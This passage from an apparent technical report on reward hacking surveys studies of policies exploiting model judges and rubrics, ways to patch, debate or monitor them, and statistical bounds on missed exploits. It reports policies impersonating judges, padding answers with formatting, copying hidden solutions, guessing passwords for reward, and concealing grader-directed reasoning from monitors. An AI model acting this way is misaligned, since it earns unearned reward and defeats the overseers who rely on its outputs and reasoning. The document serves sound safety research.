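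The wrong prediction came from one of these last two runs. The pattern with the highest remaining exposure had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge accepted 26% of all the policy's early responses. Using the pattern therefore gave the policy little advantage over an ordinary attempt, and training did not reinforce it.

Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, a second pattern took off later. In three of these, which had two planted patterns, the second took off 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The second pattern's exposure before training was between 0.9 and 1.5, lower than that of any pattern exploited first. It can still spread because GRPO compares each response with its group's average reward. When the first exploit fills most of a group, that average approaches the judge's acceptance rate for the exploit. If the judge accepts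 an opening brace 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time, then in a group where most responses open with a brace, one that begins "Thought process:" gets a reward 0.17 above average, so training starts to favour it. A developer should therefore measure exposure again at later checkpoints, because a pattern too rare to matter at the start can take over once the policy has changed.

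A patch can also be too narrow. The false-positive rate for one wording differed from the average for its family of patterns by up to 67 percentage points, so blocking one phrase may not stop similar ones from working. A broad patch may reject honest answers. The rules that Lyu and colleagues used to detect the patterns flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions, and a developer could test any patch on reference solutions in the same way before resuming training.

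The evidence comes from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on problems with an answer key. The researchers already knew all 14 patterns, and to plant them, they replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned models, so they are not 12 independent tests.

Over-crediting in open-ended work differs in that the patterns are often common from the start and each earns only part of the reward. Suppose a fifth of the 256 responses in a training step contain vague closing advice, the judge falsely credits it 60% of the time, and each false credit adds 0.3 to the reward. The policy then receives about 31 false credits per step, worth about 9 full rewards. Exposure weighted by reward is a reasonable guide to what to patch first, but Lyu and colleagues did not test it on partial credit.

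### Patching for as long as training lasts

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a long patching loop in 72 simulated environments with written rules, such as financial and immigration regulations. A 30-billion-parameter policy proposed strategies, and a simulator scored their outcomes. After each training iteration, a written patch closed every loophole the policy had used, and the policy then had to comply with the patched rules. In 32 environments, the researchers started from real regulations with their later amendments removed, and the policy rediscovered 61% of the loopholes those amendments had closed.

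The cycle of patching and retraining did not converge. Patches written by language models often closed the shallow form of a loophole but left the underlying mechanism in place, and the policy found subtler versions with further training. These loopholes were gaps in rules rather than errors by a judge, so they most resemble gaps in an incomplete rubric. The reward also gave a bonus for beating the best score so far, which may have kept the search going longer than ordinary training would. Still, a developer can't treat a long list of closed loopholes as a sign that few remain.

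### Training a critic alongside the policy

Searching for exploits by hand is slow, and the policy can change faster than people can read its answers. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, called a critic, to do the searching. For each answer, the critic names one requirement that the answer probably fails, and an outside validator checks it. If the answer fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0, and if it passes, the rewards are reversed.

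Checking one requirement can stand in for checking all of them because an answer meets every requirement exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

all requirements met ⇔ min over requirements c of R(c) = 1

where R(c) is 1 if the answer meets requirement c and 0 otherwise. A perfect critic would always pick a failed requirement if one existed. For Response A, it might pick the two named warning signs, and the validator would only have to look for them.

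Wu and colleagues tested the method on short biographies. The validator was FactScore, a tool that checks claims against Wikipedia. They trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Training method | Share of claims that were correct | Validator checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model | 72.3% | – |
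| Checking every claim | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The gains in programming were smaller. RLAC's average score across several benchmarks was 53.2 for one base model and 56.6 for another, compared with 52.3 and 55.9 for training on a fixed set of tests. RLAC used only 9% of the training problems.

The critic has to keep learning. With a frozen critic, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. The share would also fall if the policy wrote fewer bugs, but the policy trained with a learning critic scored higher on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, while its critic's success rate stayed above 39%. This suggests that the policy trained with the frozen critic had learned to avoid that critic's tests. However, the final HumanEval scores were 93.3% and 92.1%, a difference of two problems out of 164.

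In the biographies, a smaller policy trained against the frozen critic raised its accuracy partly by giving less information, which a rate of correct claims does not penalize. Its claims were 82.5% correct, compared with 81.7% for a policy trained against a learning critic. But it averaged only 17.8 correct claims and 3.8 wrong ones, compared with 21.6 correct and 4.8 wrong for the other policy. The untrained model averaged 19.6 correct claims.

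RLAC depends heavily on its validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, accuracy fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. Medical advice can't be checked as simply as a birth date can be checked against Wikipedia, so the validator would often be another model judge. Checking one named requirement is easier than scoring a whole answer, but the policy could learn to exploit that judge too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when an evaluator and a policy adapt to each other, they can settle on shared errors and less visible exploitation. The survey recommends anchoring their training to preferences from outside the loop, or making the competition between the two models rigorous.

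### Putting an opponent in front of the judge

Debate changes what the judge reads instead of changing the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One copy of the policy solves a competition-style maths problem, and another copy writes a critique of the solution. The judge reads both, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Training updates the policy in both roles, but only the solver's first answer matters after training.

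The researchers kept an answer key out of debate training and used it to measure accuracy on other problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the opponent closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between judge-only and answer-key training, or about 45%. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the answer key. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's answers included text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. With a critique, accuracy stayed near its peak. This may matter more than the 2.1-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training and is safer with a method whose accuracy stays high.

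The 45% figure is imprecise because it rests on three judge-only runs, four debate runs with different settings and one run with the answer key. If the answer-key run had peaked at 75.9%, the lower end of its interval, the same gain would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

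Slower training may explain some of the stability. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But when the researchers matched solvers and opponents from different checkpoints, neither role improved consistently after about 40% of training. The policy therefore seems to have plateaued, which slow progress alone would not explain.

The opponent exploited the judge as well. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. If the opponent always wins, good and bad solutions earn the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these experiments, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Part of the problem is that the opponent sees the solution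 before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any possible attack.

Limiting the opponent's visible critique to 50 to 150 words restored the balance, although the opponent could still reason at any length in private. It still used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. It also invented quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept a dishonest opponent if the solver's answers improve, but they recognize that a word limit may also keep the opponent from explaining a subtle error.

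Critics that did not learn during training helped no more than having no critic. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped when the judge was weak, but made no difference with the standard judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that, in its experiments, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones. Even that may not be enough, because when Kenton and colleagues trained critics with the answer key, the critics learned to recognize wrong solutions but improved only slowly at convincing the judge.

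All of this evidence comes from problems with one correct answer. A judge deciding how much credit to give vague advice may be easier to persuade, and there would be no answer key to check its grades against. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger held-out judge to measure success on open-ended tasks, but this would miss any errors the two judges share.

### Repairing a rubric before training

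A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before training a policy on it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, RubricArmor, that alternates attacks and repairs on rubrics written by language models. An attacker writes a deliberately flawed answer, and the attack succeeds if the answer earns full marks and a separate quality judge confirms that the flaw is serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed answer loses marks and a reviewing model judges that the revision preserves the valid criteria. The process ends after seven rounds, or sooner if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

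In the warfarin example, the attacker could write an answer that meets all three criteria and also recommends a dangerous dose of ibuprofen. The repair would add a criterion about safe dosage, closing a gap that a better judge could not.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. The average over nine test sets was 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics, 74.0% for the best existing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's average fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described a possible flaw instead of writing an answer that contained it. They also trained three small policies on the rubrics, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. GPT-4.1 judged those comparisons, but training can produce answers that GPT-4.1 overrates, as it did with the Llama-3.1-8B policies.

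The method has two weaknesses when exploitation is partial. It counts an attack only if the answer earns full marks, so it can miss an answer that earns 0.7 but deserves 0.4. Errors by the quality judge can also pass into the repaired rubric, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a rubric is sound. Even if attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, three failures would show with 95% confidence only that each attack's chance of success was below 63%. That bound would also apply only to that attacker, not to a policy that trains on the rubric for hundreds of steps.

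### Why an old bound does not survive a patch

Severity depends on the judge's reward, so an upper bound on severity applies to one checkpoint, one version of the judge and one rubric. If a patch changes only the judge, the auditor can rescore the sampled responses with the patched judge and keep the experts' marks. If the patch changes the rubric, the experts have to mark the responses again. In both cases, the new bound applies to the old checkpoint. Further training produces a different policy, so the auditor needs a new sample of responses.

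The sample that revealed the exploits can't show how many remain. Suppose a checkpoint has 20 kinds of exploit, each in a different 0.2% of responses, for a total prevalence of 4%. An expert reads 200 random responses. Each kind has a 33% chance of appearing at least once, so the expert finds about seven. The developer patches all of them perfectly, rescores the same 200 responses, and finds every one clean. The binomial formula then gives an upper bound of 1.5%, but about 13 kinds remain, with a total prevalence of about 2.7%.

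The bound is false because the developer chose the patches to fit the sample. If the patches worked perfectly, the sample would show no failures, however many other exploits existed. A fresh random sample of 200 would contain about five failures, which gives an upper bound of about 5.2%. Wahi's judge had the same problem, doing far better on its tuning cases than on the full set.

The patching sample can at least be used to estimate how much of the population belongs to kinds of fault that the sample missed. The standard Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size. In this example, about five kinds would appear once in the sample of 200, which gives an estimate of 2.5%, close to the true 2.7%. The method requires a random sample and a consistent way of sorting faults into kinds. The true share may be higher than the estimate, which describes the policy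 before any retraining.

Developers should therefore separate patching data from audit data before anyone reads either. Patching data does not have to be random, so experts can focus on hard prompts, high-scoring answers and faults that a critic found. Developers can also keep these cases as a regression test to check that later versions of the judge still reject old exploits. If a patched judge rejects one pattern on all 471 randomly drawn test prompts, its false-positive rate for that pattern is below 0.64% with 95% confidence. This result does not show whether the judge rejects patterns that nobody thought to test.

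Audit data has to come from prompts that nobody used for training or patching. The policy should answer them only after the developer has frozen the checkpoint, the judge and the rubric. Experts then review a random sample of the answers. At 15 minutes each, 200 reviews take 50 hours, in addition to the time spent finding exploits.

Holding prompts out of training can't replace these reviews. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was smaller with a model judge than with the answer key. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question. An exploit can therefore raise the judge's scores on held-out prompts too, and only the experts' marks would reveal it.

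If the developer patches the failures an audit finds, the audit sample becomes patching data, and the next bound requires new prompts and new reviews.

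## Reading transcripts for text aimed at the grader

An expert can review a few hundred answers in a week or two, while a training run produces hundreds of thousands. Another model can read them all and look for grader-directed text without scoring each answer again. Grader-directed text is text or reasoning that a policy produces to influence whoever scores the response rather than to help the user. It can expose an exploit and often shows how the exploit works. Experts still need to review a random sample of answers to estimate how common exploitation is.

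### Where the signs appear

A transcript contains the prompt, the policy's answer and, for many models, the reasoning that the policy writes before it answers. A developer can also record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Signs can appear in any of these places. In the warfarin example, they might look like this:

| Place | Invented example |
|---|---|
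| Answer | "This reply covers every warning sign you need to know," in an answer that names none |
| Written reasoning | "The guidelines want me to mention a pharmacist," when the prompt contains no guidelines |
| Activations | As the policy writes its closing advice, a decoding tool describes its internal state as "satisfying a checklist" |

Self-praise and claims of compliance are the easiest signs to find because they are in the text that the judge and the user read. They can be blatant, as in Google DeepMind's debate experiments, where some answers impersonated the judge.

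A reference to nonexistent guidelines is a subtler sign. It suggests that the policy has learned, over many rounds of scoring, what graders tend to want, and now treats those preferences as instructions. Signs in activations are the hardest to check, because a person can't read activations directly and has to trust a decoding tool.

### Formatting that misled GPT-4o

Text can be aimed at a grader without mentioning one. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a policy that misled its judge mainly with headings and bullet points. Su trained four small open models on each of four mixtures of tasks, for a total of 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B was trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Su also tested the policies on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training.

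| Model and questions | Answers GPT-4o accepted | Answers containing the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Trained policy, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Trained policy, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 16.0% |

The last column comes from a simple search for the reference answer or its main words. By that measure, 85% of the policy's accepted answers on SimpleQA were wrong, as were about 74% on HotpotQA. Su's training curves show a much higher acceptance rate on SimpleQA, near 95%, but Su considers the table's figures, which come from a fixed set of 150 questions, the cleaner measurement.

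Random error by the judge cannot explain the gap, because the acceptance rate stayed between 32% and 34% when Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA answers five more times. The policy had developed a distinctive style. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%.

Su then tested the effect of style by asking GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content. Acceptance of the untrained model's SimpleQA answers rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, or to 20.0% with GPT-5 as the editor. Acceptance of the exploiting policy's HotpotQA answers fell by 4 to 5 points, which suggests that they already suited the judge better than the edited versions did. But its SimpleQA answers gained 10 points when GPT-4o edited them, so the policy had not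 fully exploited the judge's bias. Su doesn't report how many edited answers contained the reference answer, so the editors may have corrected a few facts.

An auditor can measure how much text aimed at the grader adds to the reward by removing or restyling it and having the judge score the answer again. If the judge gives a warfarin answer 0.8 and the same answer without its claim of completeness 0.6, the claim added 0.2 to the reward. A computer can make this comparison on thousands of answers. The method works only for text that an editor can remove or restyle without changing the substance. Vague closing advice is part of the substance, so deleting it would change the score the answer deserves as well as the score the judge gives it.

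After the incident, Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt and has not seen the problem again. This is weak evidence that the new prompt is safer, because the old one failed in only one run of 16. If each run had a one-in-16 chance of failure, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no failures in another 16 runs with the old prompt.

### Grader awareness in activations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model released with two levels of safeguards, describes a search for signs of grader awareness that do not appear in the model's text. Anthropic uses this term for the model representing internally that something will grade its work, which it sometimes seemed to do during training.

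The researchers used natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations at one token into a short text description. For each coding-task transcript, they decoded 50 random tokens of the model's own output and had a model check whether any description concerned grading. A Claude model then read those descriptions, the nearby text, and a summary of the task and transcript. It judged whether the transcript showed unstated awareness of a grader, and whether that awareness was nominal or exploitative. Awareness is nominal if the model only registers that a grader exists, and exploitative if the model considers how the grader will interpret an action.

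Activations can add to what the text shows. In one example, a coding agent found the finished solution in a project's history, copied from it, and described its choice as ordinary engineering. The decoder described the agent's activations at that point as "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'".

Fifty tokens are a small sample of a long transcript. If the descriptions of 1% of a transcript's tokens mention grading, 50 independent draws have only a 39% chance of including at least one of those tokens (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). At 5%, the chance is 92%. Likewise, if the decoder wrongly mentions grading at 1% of tokens, 39% of the transcripts without any grader awareness will still produce at least one suspicious description, which the Claude model's second reading has to filter out.

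Anthropic divided its coding environments by the risk that the model would exploit the graders. Both kinds of awareness were more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Both also became more common in those environments during training, and nominal awareness increased more. A separate monitor read only the written reasoning and looked for references to nonexistent instructions. It also flagged more episodes as training went on, but far fewer than the decoder did.

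The gap between the decoder and the monitor may exist because the model rarely writes down what it represents internally, or because the decoder invents some of its descriptions, which Anthropic warns can happen. The monitor was also looking for a narrower sign. To check the decoder, the researchers compared the model's activations on pairs of prompts, such as one about writing code and another about writing code that a model judge will grade. The difference between the activations gives a direction associated with grading. Activations on transcripts that the decoder had marked as grader-aware pointed more strongly in such directions, which makes pure invention unlikely. The sparse autoencoder, another common tool, did not find any grader awareness.

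### What happens when researchers suppress it

A correlation between grader awareness and certain environments doesn't establish that the awareness affects anything. To test this, the researchers reduced the activations along a grading direction while the model worked, a technique called steering. They kept the change small enough that the quality of the output hardly suffered, and measured three habits in how the model presented its work:

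- It labelled minor decisions as judgement calls.
- It drew attention to its own good conduct.
- It declared that it had followed the user's instructions.

All three became less common, and the model's reward for behaviour fell too. The reward fell most when steering used the direction that most specifically described exploiting a judge. Steering seemed to affect mainly the presentation and not the solutions, although the researchers did not measure other effects.

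This is better evidence of exploitation than a decoded description because it links an internal representation to reward, but it doesn't show how severe the exploitation is. Anthropic considers the habits superficial and not obviously desirable, but a user might benefit from knowing that a decision was a close call. Only a comparison with expert scores could show how much of the lost reward was unearned.

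The experiments used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released, and Anthropic warns that the released model's results could differ significantly. Grader awareness was also low in transcripts of the model's use inside the company. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness dropped only modestly. Something else in the training prompts must therefore contribute to the habits. Anthropic saw no cause for concern about the model's alignment, but it did not directly test whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to exploit success criteria in general.

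### What models write about their graders

A monitor with a broader target can give a very different picture of written reasoning. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 read training transcripts and marked any reasoning about a grader or reward that the prompt had not mentioned. By this definition, most long coding episodes showed grader awareness from the start of reinforcement learning. On tasks from 16 coding environments, the rate was similar to that of Claude Opus 5. In environments meant to teach honesty, harmlessness and similar traits, the rate was around 5% at the end of training. Anthropic considers awareness more worrying there because it could undermine oversight of the model's values.

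The researchers separated coding from other tasks and long episodes from short ones, and found that the rate of grader awareness within each group stayed fairly constant during training. Separating by length matters because long episodes show more grader awareness and episode length changes during training. Suppose 60% of long episodes and 20% of short ones show it. If long episodes go from 50% to 80% of the total, the overall rate rises from 40% to 52% although neither group's rate has changed. An auditor who saw only the overall rate could mistake this rise for learned exploitation.

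OpenAI's models did show a rise that longer reasoning could not explain. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied part of the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before it had received any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the scenario the model has been given. Metagaming became more common on tests of both capability and alignment. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, it rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

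Incentives in the prompt affected a related sign, reasoning about being in an evaluation. In one test, the model learned from the prompt that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Such reasoning increased during training in this version, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment.

A search for obvious words would have missed much of this reasoning. The model increasingly used terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be scoring it, and a term's meaning could change during training. It also wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found such terms only through extensive manual review. A monitor that relies on a fixed vocabulary will therefore miss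 more as training continues, even without deliberate concealment.

### Signs without exploitation, and exploitation without signs

Suppose the policy correctly names two warning signs of bleeding and then adds, "This answer meets all safety criteria." That sentence is aimed at a grader, but the answer may deserve every point it receives. Half of Response A's reward is unearned, yet someone reading it for text aimed at the grader would find nothing, because it contains no self-praise and no mention of a grader.

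In real transcripts too, a model can mention a grader without exploiting it. Most long coding episodes in the training of Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader, but Anthropic does not think most of the flagged cases involved exploitation. On a large family of coding environments, Claude Opus 4.8 found that only about 0.06% of episodes earned reward by cheating, defined as obtaining answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. Roughly 20% of episodes on a set of shared environments included attempts to cheat. These figures do not cover answers that a judge simply scored too generously. In OpenAI's tests, Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise found metagaming alongside both aligned and misaligned actions.

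A sign is informative only if it is more common in exploitative episodes than in sound ones. Suppose 5% of episodes are exploitative:

| Sign | Exploitative episodes with it | Sound episodes with it | Chance that an episode with the sign is exploitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of a grader | 80% | 60% | 6.6% |
| A plan to mislead the grader | 40% | 1% | 68% |

The broad sign appears in more of the exploitative episodes, but it is very weak evidence that any given episode is exploitative. The narrow sign is much stronger evidence, but it is absent from 60% of exploitative episodes. This difference is the practical reason to separate nominal from exploitative awareness.

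Some exploits are actions rather than text. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, manual review found that some computer-use tasks rewarded destructive behaviour. In a few tasks, the model reached a login screen without having been given a password and earned reward by guessing common ones. A password guess contains no text addressed to a grader. Anthropic notes that even model-based classifiers often could not tell whether an action in such complex settings should count as an exploit. A full audit of the computer-use environments then found that around half either rewarded exploits or left room for them.

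### An agent that compares checkpoints

A single response with headings or a kind closing phrase looks normal. A reviewer can spot the pattern only by seeing that such responses were rare at step 50 and very common at step 150. Wang and colleagues built a detection agent around this idea and tested it in CHERRL, where they had planted one bias in each judge and so knew roughly when exploitation began.

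The agent is a language model with tools for reading training logs and analysing them with code. For each response, it is given the training step, the prompt, the answer, the rubric and the final score, but not the planted bonus or the score without it. It compares early and late responses, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when it began to spread. It then examines high-scoring responses. The agent raises an alarm only if a proposed shortcut passes these checks.

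Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler monitor that judges the policy's reasoning one step at a time:

| Dataset and rewarded feature | Most common onset and range (steps) | Detection agent | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, rigid format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
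| HealthBench, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

The detection agent found exploitation in all six runs. Its estimates differed from the most common onset by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the rigid format, where the onset itself is ambiguous. Four of the six estimates fell inside the range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps too early. The monitor missed every HealthBench run. When it was also given the scores, it still missed three runs and its timing on the others got worse. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, found exploitation in all six runs with each of four underlying models, but its total timing error was 198 to 420 steps, compared with 120 for the detection agent.

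All six runs in the test contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The agent detected all six, but even if the runs were a random sample of possible exploits, the 95% upper bound on the share it would miss is 39%. In fact, each run had one planted bias with a recognizable feature, while a real judge has many overlapping biases.

An alarm also identifies a pattern and when it began, but not how severe the exploitation is. If the agent reports that vague closing advice began to spread at step 90, a developer knows which checkpoints to distrust and what to ask experts about. The experts still have to decide how much of the reward those answers deserved.

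### Turning flags into an upper bound

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 training episodes and flags 500. Experts review all 500 and confirm that 300 are exploitative. Dividing 300 by 100,000 gives a rate of 0.3%, which is correct only if none of the other 99,500 episodes are exploitative.

To bound what the monitor missed, experts review 300 random unflagged episodes and find them all clean. By the zero-failure formula, the rate among unflagged episodes is below 0.99% with 95% confidence. The whole calculation is:

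| Part of the population | Episodes | Most that could be exploitative | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 300, known from full review | 0.30% |
| Unflagged | 99,500 | 989, from the upper bound | 0.99% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,289 | 1.29% |

The upper bound is more than four times the naive rate, and over three-quarters of it comes from episodes the monitor did not flag. Reviewing the flagged episodes again would not lower it. To bring the upper bound below 0.5%, experts would need about 1,490 clean reviews of unflagged episodes. The calculation assumes the experts make no mistakes in either group.

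The same steps work for graded severity. If the 300 confirmed episodes average 0.4 in severity and the 300 unflagged ones all score zero, the flagged group contributes 0.12 percentage points to mean severity across all episodes. The unflagged group could contribute up to 0.99 points, so the upper bound on mean severity is about 1.1%.

A monitor can even make the bound looser if its flags take up too much of the experts' time. If the experts in this example had drawn their 800 episodes at random from the whole population, a true rate of 0.3% would typically have produced two or three failures, for an upper bound of about 0.8% or 1.0%. They could also have counted all 500 flagged episodes as exploitative without reviewing them, and used all 800 reviews on unflagged ones. If those reviews had found no exploitation, the bound would have been 0.87%.

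Reviewing flagged transcripts still finds exploits faster than reviewing random ones. In the example, it found 300 cases for a developer to study, whereas 800 random reviews would have found two or three. An auditor should decide in advance how many reviews to use for finding exploits and how many for bounding the number that remain unfound.

Published monitoring rates often resemble the naive figure. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. Both figures count only cases that a monitor flagged and a person confirmed, so they are minimum estimates for the samples. The true rates depend on how much the monitor missed.

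### Measuring what the monitor misses

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of exploitative episodes that a monitor flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, which was 60% in the example. The expert reviews also put a lower limit on recall. If as many as 989 exploitative episodes went unflagged, the monitor caught 300 out of 1,289, or 23%. The data are therefore consistent with any recall from 23% to 100%.

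Some monitors have lower recall by design. Anthropic, for example, designed a classifier to flag only clear-cut cases in which a model's final report contradicts what the model did. It flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes on a set of environments shared with earlier models. Such a rate can be far below the true rate, but it is useful for comparing models on the same tasks if the classifier's recall is similar for each model.

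Auditors can use planted cases to measure a monitor's recall more precisely, as they can with an expert's sensitivity. Suppose an auditor hides 60 known exploits among ordinary episodes and the monitor flags 54 of them. Its recall on such cases is at least 81% with 95% confidence. If its recall on real exploits were also at least 81%, the 300 confirmed cases would imply a total of at most about 370, or 0.37% of all episodes. This upper bound is much tighter than 1.29% and requires no reviews of unflagged episodes.

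The smaller figure holds only if the planted cases resemble the real ones. For example, 300 episodes might contain obvious self-praise, which the monitor always catches, and another 900 might contain vague closing advice, which it never catches. If the auditor plants only self-praise, measured recall will be 100%, while true recall is 25%. The monitor's output would not reveal the difference, but a random sample of 300 unflagged episodes would include at least one of the 900 about 93% of the time.

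Policies trained in an environment such as CHERRL could supply more realistic test cases than an auditor could write by hand, because their exploits developed under reward. The researchers also know which feature the judge over-credits. Auditors should report recall separately for each kind of exploit. Signs in activations need the same test. An auditor could plant episodes in which the model knowingly wrote for a grader and count how many the decoder identifies, but it is difficult to establish what a model did knowingly.

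### Why the flags should stay out of the reward

Once a monitor works, a developer may want to subtract reward whenever it flags a transcript. The policy can then avoid the penalty by exploiting the judge less or by exploiting it in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Training favours both equally because only the score affects it.

Suppose there are 1,000 exploitative episodes in 100,000 and the monitor flags 800 of them. After training against the flags, it flags only 80. Two very different outcomes could explain this:

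| Outcome | Exploitative episodes | Monitor's recall | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy exploits the judge less | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| The policy hides its exploitation | 1,000 | 8% | 80 |

The flags can't distinguish a policy that hides its exploitation from one that has really changed. The recall measured before training doesn't help, because training may have altered it. Experts who read 300 random episodes would find at least one exploitative case 95% of the time if the policy were hiding its exploitation, and 26% of the time if it had really changed.

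A similar ambiguity can arise without deliberate training against a monitor. In the log-falsification test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in o3's capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In another test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period, so the later training did not reduce it in every setting. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against written reasoning or internal probes may teach a model to avoid detection. Anthropic came to believe that something similar had happened by accident to Claude Mythos Preview, whose reasoning became less informative to monitors after the code that computed its rewards had read that reasoning.

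For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its internal probes on every transcript for most of the later training, but never used their scores directly as a training signal. The researchers sometimes fixed problems that the probes revealed. Such fixes also favour exploits that the probes miss, because those exploits remain. This selection pressure is much weaker than that from a penalty on every response, because it acts through a small number of human decisions.

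*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a method for rewarding openness. It plants an influence in the prompt and gives the highest reward when the policy's answer follows the influence and its written reasoning admits this. A model judge decides whether each condition holds. An answer that shows neither the influence nor an admission earns zero, so a policy could gain reward by following planted influences more often and admitting to them. The policy also learns to write these admissions for a judge, so an auditor who later reads them as evidence would need to check that they describe what really changed the answer, for example by removing the influence and sampling again.

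A developer who does train on one monitor's flags can keep a second monitor out of training, as with a held-out judge. The second monitor should look at different evidence, such as activations if the first reads the text, because a policy that learns to avoid certain phrases will evade any monitor that looks for them. The developer also needs to measure the second monitor's recall on the final checkpoint, using new planted cases.

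## Repeating the audit during training and stating what it assures

Each upper bound so far describes a single checkpoint. A training run produces dozens of checkpoints, and the policy changes between them. Auditing several checkpoints gives the developer more chances to publish a false bound, and even a correct bound doesn't cover the training steps after its checkpoint.

### Why twenty 95% bounds are weaker than one

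Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, and slightly more than 1% of the responses from each exceed the severity threshold. An auditor who reads 299 random responses from one checkpoint has about a 5% chance of finding them all clean and wrongly concluding that prevalence is below 1%. If the auditor does this at all 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false conclusion is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A developer who audits every checkpoint and releases one that passes would therefore have about a 64% chance of releasing a policy with a false bound.

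The simplest correction divides the 5% error equally among the 20 audits, which leaves 0.25% for each. A clean sample then has to satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.0025, so each checkpoint needs 597 clean reviews instead of 299. The chance that any of the 20 bounds is false is at most 5%, even if the audits are not independent. The number of reviews per checkpoint only doubles because it grows logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

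An equal split is wasteful if the developer mainly cares about the last checkpoint. The auditor could assign 4% of the error to that audit and divide the other 1% among the 19 earlier ones, which only need to show that prevalence is below 5%:

| Plan | Clean reviews per checkpoint | Total |
|---|---|---|
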